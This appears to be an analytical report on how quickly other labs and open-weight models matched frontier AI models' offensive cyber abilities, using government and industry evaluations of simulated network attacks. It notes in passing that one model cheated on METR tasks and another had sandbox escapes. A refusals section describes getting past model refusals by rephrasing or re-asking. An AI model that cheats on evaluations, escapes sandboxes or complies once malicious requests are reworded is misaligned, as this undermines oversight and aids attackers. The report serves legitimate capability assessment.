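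The 5% rule favors followers, especially those that have taken few tests. Their true ability is more uncertain, so they can more easily come out ahead in one re-run out of twenty, which can make the lag look shorter.

### Time horizons and doubling times

A time horizon describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. To calculate one, AISI first assigns each of its short tasks a human completion time. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then tests the model on all the tasks and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

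AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the model's speed. It applies only to tasks like AISI's, since models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly and have no trouble with some that people find hard.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

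The 4.7-month doubling time doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving out one at a time gave results between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate software engineering tests. In June 2025, Peters (2025) had estimated roughly five months for cyber tasks, using five sets of tests and a 50% success threshold.

A doubling time makes it possible to convert a difference in horizons into a lag:

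lag = doubling time × log₂(leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the two models. Suppose a hypothetical leader has a horizon of two hours and the follower has one of 40 minutes. The ratio is 3, and log₂ 3 is about 1.58, so the follower is about 1.58 doublings behind. At 4.7 months per doubling, the lag is 7.4 months. With the same test results, AISI's earlier estimate of 8 months per doubling would give a lag of 12.7 months.

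The ECI is a rough check on this kind of conversion. Epoch AI said when it launched the index that a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. In early 2026 open-weight models were 8 points behind on average. That gap is 1.6 doublings, or 6.7 months at 4.2 months per doubling, which is closer to the six months Epoch AI found under its stricter rule than to the four months it reported.

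The conversion stops working once the leader can solve even the longest tasks in the test. Only six of AISI's tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. AISI could therefore say that the model's horizon was long but not how long, and any lag calculated from it would be very uncertain.

### Which way the errors push

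Tests that have become too easy are one of the worst of several common problems that make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI says early comparisons put GPT-5.5 about level with Mythos Preview partly because both scored near the maximum on the tests in use. Newer tests such as ExploitBench then revealed a large gap. Epoch AI also finds that tests tend to become too easy within one to three years. AISI's Zero Energy range lasted a much shorter time, judging by the headline of Kovacs (2026), *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

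The highest achievable score on a test can also be well below 100%. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws could lead to the full result the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, so a model that scores 39% has solved about 60% of what is possible. Without that correction, models scoring close to 65% would seem to have much more room to improve than they do.

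Token limits usually favour the follower as well, because recent models gain the most from higher limits. AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time, but this can hide part of a leader's advantage. The limit doesn't seem to have distorted the short-task result for GLM-5.2, because AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to the same models when it used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each.

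Public tests are also a problem because developers can tune their models to them, or the answers can end up in the training data. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI, which included non-public tests and committed to its selection before seeing the results, found it was eight months behind.

An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, found a similar pattern in mid-2026. For each benchmark, the analysts recorded when a closed model and an open-weight model each first passed a given score. Open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, so public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

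None of the 17 tests was specifically about cybersecurity, so the factor may be different for hacking. The private figure may also be somewhat too high, because some testers keep their questions secret by running open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. Still, the finding is a good reason to distrust a short lag measured only on public tests.

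Poor elicitation of the follower makes the lag look too long. AISI did not try to find the best tools and settings for the open-weight models in its July comparison, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. A criminal group, by contrast, could spend weeks adapting one model to one kind of attack. CAISI guarded against simpler mistakes by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on hardware it rented and checking that it could reproduce one of the developer's published scores.

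CAISI and AISI tested the American closed models in the Kimi K3 assessment with system-level safeguards off. Leaving the safeguards on would have made those models look weaker and the lag look shorter. Testing without safeguards correctly measures the gap in ability but overstates the gap in what an ordinary attacker can use.

Small samples can make an estimate too high or too low. The joint assessment estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than for other models. Measured lags also change in steps, because testers can compare a follower with only a limited number of leading models. For example, if a follower is slightly weaker than Opus 4.6 and the next model down in the comparison is Opus 4.5, its measured lag grows by more than two months.

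None of these figures include unreleased models. Leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so the gap between what the leaders have built and what a follower has released is larger than the published lag. A company may also improve a model without renaming it. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview that completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower. Followers can have unreleased models too, but those don't help outsiders until someone releases or steals them.

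### Why a past lag doesn't predict the next one

AISI warned that its July result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Nobody can measure a lag until the follower has caught up. GLM-5.2 showed how long an open-weight model took to reach the leaders' level of February 2026, or of November 2025 on the ranges, but not how long one would take to reach the level of April.

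The gap between leaders and followers also changes over time. AISI measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, then four to seven months in July 2026. A sudden jump in capability makes forecasting even harder, because the same lag can lead to two very different forecasts.

One way to estimate when rivals will match a jump in capability is to add the past lag to the date of the jump. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between August and November. This assumes that rivals can match a jump as quickly as they matched ordinary progress.

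The other approach assumes that followers keep improving at the old, steady rate. Epoch AI estimated in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in Epoch's Cyber ECI, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On the old trend, the leaders would have reached that level around November 2026. Followers four to seven months behind the trend would reach it between March and June 2027.

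The lag alone is not a reason to prefer either forecast. The earlier dates are more plausible if a jump comes from a method that competitors can easily copy, and the later dates if it comes from resources they don't have. Graham's range, October 2026 to October 2027, included all of the later forecast and the end of the earlier one.

By 29 September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview. That date is much closer to the earlier forecast than to the later one.

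## How fast other closed labs matched Mythos Preview

OpenAI was the first competitor to match Mythos Preview. It released GPT-5.5 about 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and in AISI's tests GPT-5.5 performed about as well as an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version, which OpenAI probably took between two and a half and five months to match. There is much less evidence on Google, Meta and xAI.

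### The two versions of Mythos Preview

AISI first tested a copy of Mythos Preview saved partway through its development. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this copy succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level short tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network included in the simulation.

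AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which did better on both ranges. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that this was the version Anthropic's partners had. Epoch AI calls it the April version.

| Complete attacks on AISI's ranges | Early Mythos Preview | April Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
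| Cooling Tower | None | 3 of 10 | None |

The difference on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself. Two models that each succeed half the time would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts each about 26% of the time. Cooling Tower is more informative, since a model with a 30% chance of completing it on each attempt would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time.

XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, had ten of its experts examine Mythos Preview. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes XBOW's main test, which uses open-source web applications, each frozen at a version with a known flaw. A model has up to 80 actions, such as running a script, to find the flaw and prove that it can be exploited. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code.

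XBOW was most impressed by how well Mythos Preview reads code. In tests on the V8 sandbox, a protective layer in the Chrome browser's JavaScript software, Mythos Preview found real flaws, while the many flaws reported by earlier approaches had all been false. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at judging whether a script was safe to run on a live site, with 77.8% accuracy compared to 81.2%. XBOW also found that taking away the live site hurt performance more than taking away the source code. XBOW sells live-site testing, so it has a commercial interest in that result.

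Mythos Preview's lead was clearest in building exploits. According to Epoch AI, the model exploited every flaw tested in Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. Anthropic's Firefox experiment is further evidence of this lead.

It is harder to say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for such flaws, so the extra spending may explain some of the increase. In the heavily audited curl library, which developers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

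Mozilla's security fixes to Firefox offer a rough way to separate the model's effect from that of the effort around it. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin estimates that Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when it had an automated search system and Opus 4.6. In April, with Mythos Preview, it fixed 423. Wiblin concludes that the search system and the new model both made a large difference. The comparison doesn't hold spending constant, so it can't show how many flaws each model would find for the same money.

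### GPT-5.5 in April

XBOW (2026), which had early access to GPT-5.5, wrote on 23 April that it was "by all accounts" "rather comparable" to Mythos, except that OpenAI was releasing it freely. AISI published its first comparison a week later. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos, and beat Mythos on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. AISI later gave GPT-5.5's result as three of ten. Axios concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected.

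That comparison used the early version of Mythos Preview. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests and found GPT-5.5 very close to the early version but well behind the April version. The April version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 was one to five months, which overlaps slightly with the interval for Mythos Preview.

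These figures measure how far each model was ahead of the trend, not how long OpenAI would need to catch up. On the old trend, OpenAI would match the April version in early November. If it stayed two to three months ahead of that trend, it would match that version roughly between about 7 August and 7 September.

Epoch AI's index may slightly understate Mythos Preview's lead because it leaves out the April version's result on Cooling Tower. AISI reported how often that version completed Cooling Tower but not the average number of steps it completed, which Epoch AI needed to include the result. But the index mostly measures exploit-building, where Mythos Preview was strongest, so a comparison based on finding flaws might show a smaller gap.

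XBOW's full results also put Mythos Preview ahead. On a chart that The Decoder reproduced, its odds of finding a flaw were about 11 to 1, compared with about 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5. These odds correspond to success rates of roughly 92% and 88%, so GPT-5.5 missed about 12 flaws in every 100, while Mythos Preview missed about 8.

Ziegler found that Mythos Preview was not the best model on XBOW's tests when all the models had the same budget in dollars. Mythos Preview was expensive, so running GPT-5.5 for longer was often the better choice. For someone with a fixed budget and plenty of time, OpenAI may therefore have matched Mythos Preview as soon as it released GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 would not be a match for someone who needs to get through a difficult attack that it can't complete at any price.

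The 16 days between the two announcements are also a poor measure of how fast a competitor can respond, because OpenAI must have been developing GPT-5.5 before anything about Mythos Preview was public. XBOW was invited to test Mythos Preview around the middle of March, and had GPT-5.5 for "the last couple of weeks" before 23 April. Outside testers therefore got access to the two models perhaps three or four weeks apart.

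### GPT-5.6 Sol in June

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in late June, at first only to users the White House had approved. It planned to expand access over several weeks. METR (2026) published an evaluation of the model on 26 June, about 2.6 months after the Mythos announcement.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Sol discovered several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let someone with a restricted, read-only account run commands on the server. Irregular estimated that an experienced specialist would need several days for that work. But GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws in the evaluation, so Irregular did not regard finding them as a new threshold.

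CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks, provides the best direct comparison between Sol and the Mythos models. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the scores different labs report are comparable. The table combines the scores Epoch AI collected with those Irregular and Meta published.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 29.2% |
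| GPT-5.5 | April | 26.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | 27% to 28% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 59% |

Sol and GPT-5.5 both score nearly the same as Mythos Preview, and a three-point gap is too small to rank them on a test with only about eleven scenarios. Judged by this test alone, OpenAI had caught up in April. This result is the strongest evidence against Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview was far ahead, although the test doesn't measure exploit-building separately.

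Sol also seems to build exploits at least about as well as April's Mythos Preview. Goryachev gives an ExploitBench score of 78.5% for Sol, the model before Astra, and Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* gives 78% for Mythos 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at such tasks. This comparison assumes that both scores come from similar settings.

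It is quite uncertain whether the two companies' scores are comparable. ExploitBench gives partial credit, a developer can raise a score by letting a model reason for longer, and neither report establishes that the companies tested under the same conditions. The scores are at least plausible, since The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench in the joint test by AISI and CAISI.

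METR's time horizon for Sol doesn't show whether Sol matched Mythos Preview, because METR used software tasks rather than cyber tests and Sol cheated on some of them. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Sol had probably matched Mythos Preview by the end of June, but nobody has published a full comparison with Mythos Preview's April version on the same cyber ranges.

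### Google, Meta and xAI

Most published scores for Google and Meta are very low, but some are too old to show how quickly either lab matched Mythos Preview. Epoch AI lists 0% on CyScenarioBench for both Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's first Muse Spark model. Google released Gemini 3 Pro before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so that score shows only Google's starting point.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came much closer to Mythos Preview at finding flaws than Gemini 3 Pro's score on long attacks would suggest. XBOW's chart puts it in a group of earlier models with odds of success between about 2:1 and 5:1, or a success rate of 67% to 83%, compared with roughly 92% for Mythos Preview. A test of Gemini 4 on the same challenges would show whether Google has closed the rest of the gap, but neither AISI's nor Irregular's report on Astra includes one.

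Meta had not matched Mythos Preview at long attacks by 9 July. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 0.5% on CyScenarioBench in Meta's own evaluation, published three months after the Mythos announcement. Better prompting or tools might have raised that score, but probably not to near 29%.

xAI's models are missing from the two best comparisons, Epoch AI's list of CyScenarioBench scores and AISI's April chart of The Last Ones, which covers nine models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. They could be anywhere from far behind Mythos Preview to level with it. General rankings for coding or reasoning wouldn't be a good substitute, since even capture-the-flag scores were a poor guide to Muse Spark 1.1's weakness at long attacks.

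### Was the capability ever exclusive?

Some security researchers argued that competitors were not behind. On 14 April, one week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could reproduce findings the company had published. Vidoc used public cases that the software's makers had already patched. It concluded that the main building blocks were available outside Project Glasswing, but that using them reliably was still "the real moat".

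According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE similarly claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

Recognising a known flaw is much easier than finding a new one. A tester working from a published case knows which program to examine, that it contains a flaw, and when the search has succeeded. Even if the tester tells the model none of this, they have chosen a program that has a flaw to find.

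Suppose five of a program's 10,000 files contain a serious flaw, and a model correctly flags 90% of the flawed files but also wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. If a tester shows it only the five flawed files, it will find four or five of them and look excellent. If it searches the whole program, it will also raise about 200 false alarms, and somebody will have to check each one. The first test would not reveal this problem because it includes no sound files.

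Mythos Preview seems to have had an advantage in avoiding false alarms. The maintainers of curl and the internet company Cloudflare both remarked on how few it raised. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because the model is so good at building exploits, which prove that a suspected flaw is real. XBOW's experience with the V8 sandbox, where earlier approaches had produced only false alarms, fits this explanation.

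Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose code experts had reviewed heavily. Wiblin says other models might have been able to find it, but nobody had used them to do so. This is evidence that the flaw was hard to find in practice. It is weaker evidence that other models were less capable, because perhaps nobody had spent as much money looking.

Wiblin gave a 50% chance that people had overstated Mythos Preview's abilities. He also withdrew his earlier claim that it could break into almost any computer on Earth. Anthropic had not shown that the model could break into fully updated versions of all the main operating systems, and finding major flaws in a system is not the same as combining enough of them to get in.

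Vidoc's result therefore suggests only that other companies' public models already had many of the component skills in April. It doesn't show that GPT-5.4 could have produced Anthropic's findings from scratch, at a similar cost and with as few false alarms. Vidoc concedes much of this in its remark about reliability. If the sceptics are right, some of the ability was already public, and so available to attackers, before Anthropic restricted its model.

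### Who has matched Astra?

The next jump came from OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Astra scored 59% on CyScenarioBench, about twice Mythos Preview's score and far above Mythos 5's 36.7%. In Irregular's tests, it also found several zero-days that Sol had missed, and its successful runs were much cheaper than Sol's, assuming both models cost the same per token.

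Anthropic now had to catch up. Around the time Astra launched, Anthropic had Mythos 5.1, which it said met or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. It also said the model substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it reported, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Neither comparison is with Astra, so Mythos 5.1 could still be well behind it.

Mythos 5.2 is a more likely match. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced it on 9 November, 67 days after Astra's release. Fable 5.2 again differs from Mythos 5.2 only in its safeguards, so testing either model with its safeguards off would measure the same ability. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 better than Mythos 5.1 at discovering vulnerabilities. That improvement doesn't establish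 that Mythos 5.2 equals Astra, but if it does, Anthropic caught up in a little over two months.

The obvious way to check would be to run Mythos 5.2 and Gemini 4 on Zero Energy, the network that both Astra models solved. AISI's report of 1 December covers only OpenAI models, though AISI said it expected to test other labs' models later. Mythos 5, which dates from June, has since failed on that network. This shows that Anthropic was behind in June, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic was still behind in November.

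Another company may therefore have matched Astra by early December, three months after its launch, without a suitable test to show it. The lag could be shorter than three months, and no date for a match is known. GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved Zero Energy much faster than the first Astra did, so a competitor that matches the September model could still be behind OpenAI's latest one.

### The forecast for closed labs

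Graham's window of six to eighteen months began on 7 October 2026. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview before then under every plausible meaning of "similar powers".

| What counts as "similar" | First OpenAI model | Date | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as good as the early version on AISI's tests | GPT-5.5 | About 23 April | About 16 days |
| Probably level with the April version at exploits and long attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Late June | About 2.6 months |
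| Clearly stronger than the April version | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 4.9 months |

If "similar" is read loosely, the forecast looks badly wrong, since GPT-5.5 arrived more than five months before the window opened. That miss is hard to dismiss as a technicality, because AISI counted GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as two of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. But GPT-5.5 couldn't complete Cooling Tower and was well behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so a reader who took "similar" to mean similar to the model Anthropic's partners used could reasonably reject April as the date of the match.

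Graham's forecast looks more accurate under the strict meaning, which requires a rival to be clearly stronger. The safest date is then 3 September, only 34 days before the forecast window opened, which would be a small error for a forecast with no published method. But this test is lenient, because a rival can have similar capabilities without being clearly better. The evidence on Sol makes late June the more likely date for a true match.

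OpenAI's limited releases should still count against the forecast, because Mythos Preview's own release was limited too. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave a less restricted version only to vetted defenders. Its first release of Sol was also limited.

The best defence of the forecast is that Graham spoke of "other AI companies" in the plural. OpenAI is the only other closed lab with a dated match. Meta was still far behind in July, and the available tests don't establish a date for Google or xAI. If he meant that several closed labs would reach this level, the forecast remains open until October 2027.

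In May, The Decoder quoted Graham as saying that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer models. Astra arguably made it look that way on long attacks in less than four months. Anthropic itself estimated that many other companies would have models of this class between December 2026 and June 2027. That estimate is harder to judge, because a company can have such a model for months before anyone outside can test it.

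## How fast open-weight models have followed

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the first open-weight model to match a Mythos model on AISI's cyber ranges, which test attacks on simulated company networks. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November 2026, 6.9 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI did not test how well Kimi builds exploits, the ability that most worried Anthropic in April.

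### From Kimi K2 Thinking to GLM-5.2

At the end of 2025, open-weight models still scored below closed models that had come out half a year earlier. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025, on two public sets of cyber tasks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and CVE-Bench uses known flaws in web software. CAISI compared the results with those of several other models, including three from DeepSeek:

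| Model | Type | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | Closed | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Open-weight | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open-weight | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-weight | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open-weight | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Kimi K2 Thinking did worse on both tests than Opus 4, which Anthropic had released five and a half months earlier, so its lag on these tests was longer than that. This fits AISI's finding, from internal tests, that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind.

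By July 2026 the gap was smaller. AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months, based mainly on GLM-5.2. In the institute's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks, a lag of five months, but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 seven months before V4-Pro, and it was not a leading model for cyber tasks even at release. For attacks on whole networks, AISI's estimate therefore applies to the best open-weight model of the time, and DeepSeek's model was further behind.

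GLM-5.2 was also far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. In CAISI's July tests it scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

Both open-weight models were cheaper to use than the closed models they matched. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices:

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
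|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a cyber range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 76% of the time. More attempts wouldn't help if the model got stuck at the same step every time. The real costs may differ from the advertised ones because AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies.

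### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, at first only through its own service. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment a week later, before the weights were due. They called it preliminary, and they ran only a few of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, less than half the 76.2% average of the leading American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The institutes did not name the American models. K3 completed none of the 41 exploits, while the American models completed 20 on average. If K3 had had even a 7% chance of completing each exploit, it would have failed all 41 only about 5% of the time.

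K3 did better at attacking a network. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten.

Those ten attempts support two different estimates of the lag. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this range, and K3 came out 100 days after its announcement, which suggests a lag of a little over three months. But K3 averaged 17 steps, far below the 22 that even the early version of Mythos Preview reached and close to the 16 that AISI had recorded for Opus 4.6. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 gives a lag of 5.3 months. The second estimate is more reliable because it uses all ten attempts, while the first relies on a single success that could easily be luck.

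Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 is the first open-weight model the company has seen complete one of CyScenarioBench's long attacks. GLM-5.2 had often finished the early stages but never a whole challenge. K3 solved no challenges in FrontierCyber, where GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 of 226. Irregular ran K3 on hardware it chose rather than through Moonshot's service.

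Irregular reports that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, and that closed models began solving parts of it early in 2026. K3 did the same a few months later, so Irregular suggests that the gap may be shrinking for some long attacks. This evidence is fairly weak, because a single success is enough to reach that point. Mythos Preview was already succeeding 29.2% of the time in April, and Irregular gives no success rate for K3.

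Irregular attributes the leading closed models' advantage over K3 less to knowledge of cybersecurity than to reliability. It says they are better at keeping track of a long operation, recovering when something fails, and turning partial progress into a finished attack. That agrees with the joint assessment, in which K3 made progress on many exploits but finished none.

### GLM-5.3 in October

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index by October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores:

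| Model | Type | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 171 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Closed | 165 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Closed | 162 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 (March) | Closed | 157 |

Barry concluded that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind. GLM-5.3 had passed GPT-5.4 but was still two points behind GPT-5.5 and five behind Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. A gap as small as two points may therefore not be real.

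### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

On 8 December, AISI published the strongest evidence so far. It compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with better defences than its older ones. Both models had the same tools and no internet access. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and Kimi as Moonshot had released it.

Faisal (2026) describes the three networks in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and the machines sign their traffic so that others can detect tampering. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps.

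Doing Life Advanced is harder. The model starts outside the network with no password, and its only target is a website the designers deliberately left vulnerable. The machines inside have up-to-date patches, and user accounts have fewer privileges. The third network is Zero Energy, which both of OpenAI's Astra models solved.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, complete attacks | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
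| Doing Life, average progress | Step 20 of 23 | Step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced, complete attacks | 1 of 10 | None of 10 |
| Zero Energy, complete attacks | None of 12 | None of 12 |

Mythos 5 came close on Doing Life Advanced, reaching step 21 in its best attempt, and the two models' average progress there was similar.

Kimi finished slightly ahead, but the samples are much too small to call it the better model. Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts at Doing Life, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Mythos 5 succeeded in two, which gives a range of about 3% to 56%. The average progress is better evidence that the models are close, because it also includes how far they got in failed attempts. AISI claims only that they performed comparably, and says it can't rule out modest differences.

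The result on Zero Energy separates both models from OpenAI's. A model with a 22% chance of success on each attempt would fail twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so Kimi and Mythos 5 probably both have a lower chance than that. But two scores of zero don't show which model came closer, so the claim that Kimi matches Mythos 5 depends on the two Doing Life networks.

Those networks were easier to attack than a well-run company's would be. Like AISI's older ranges, they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Both had a planted path to the target, and none of the three ranges included cloud services. In the blog post that Martin quotes, AISI cautions that success on them doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network. But many small companies have antivirus software and nobody watching for intruders. K3's only success in July was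 on an almost undefended network, and by October its successor could sometimes defeat basic precautions.

### What an attack with Kimi costs

Faisal reports that each successful Kimi run cost around $42, which leaves out the failed attempts. If those cost the same, ten attempts on Doing Life would cost about $420 and produce three successes, or about $140 per success. The single success on Doing Life Advanced would have cost about $420.

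Failed attempts may well cost more than successful ones, because a stuck model can keep going until it reaches the limit of 200 million tokens. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). At these rates, 200 million tokens would cost at least $400. The successful runs must have finished well within the limit or consisted mostly of repeated text, which Moonshot bills at a separate rate.

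AISI gave no cost for Mythos 5, as Martin points out, so the test doesn't show that Kimi is cheaper for the same work. Kimi's advertised prices suggest that the large discounts of the summer have shrunk. Willison notes that it costs the same per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Even so, $420 is far less than a ransomware gang could earn from one company.

Running Moonshot's model without using its service takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. Few criminal groups could run the model on machines they own. Many would have to rent from a hosting company, which might notice what they were doing.

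### Refusals

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and testers had also had little trouble with refusals from earlier open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused short tasks, but AISI got around this by asking again.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that whether a model refuses a request depends heavily on the wording. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without mentioning a crime. Kimi's full compliance with AISI's tasks therefore doesn't establish that it would help somebody who openly described a crime, though an attacker has little reason to describe one.

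### Why the estimates differ

The published lags for 2026 are mostly between four and seven months, but they come from different skills and different ways of counting. The figures for Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3 below are calculations from the test results and release dates:

| Open-weight model | Evidence | Closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | CAISI, two public tests | Below Claude Opus 4 | Over 5.5 months |
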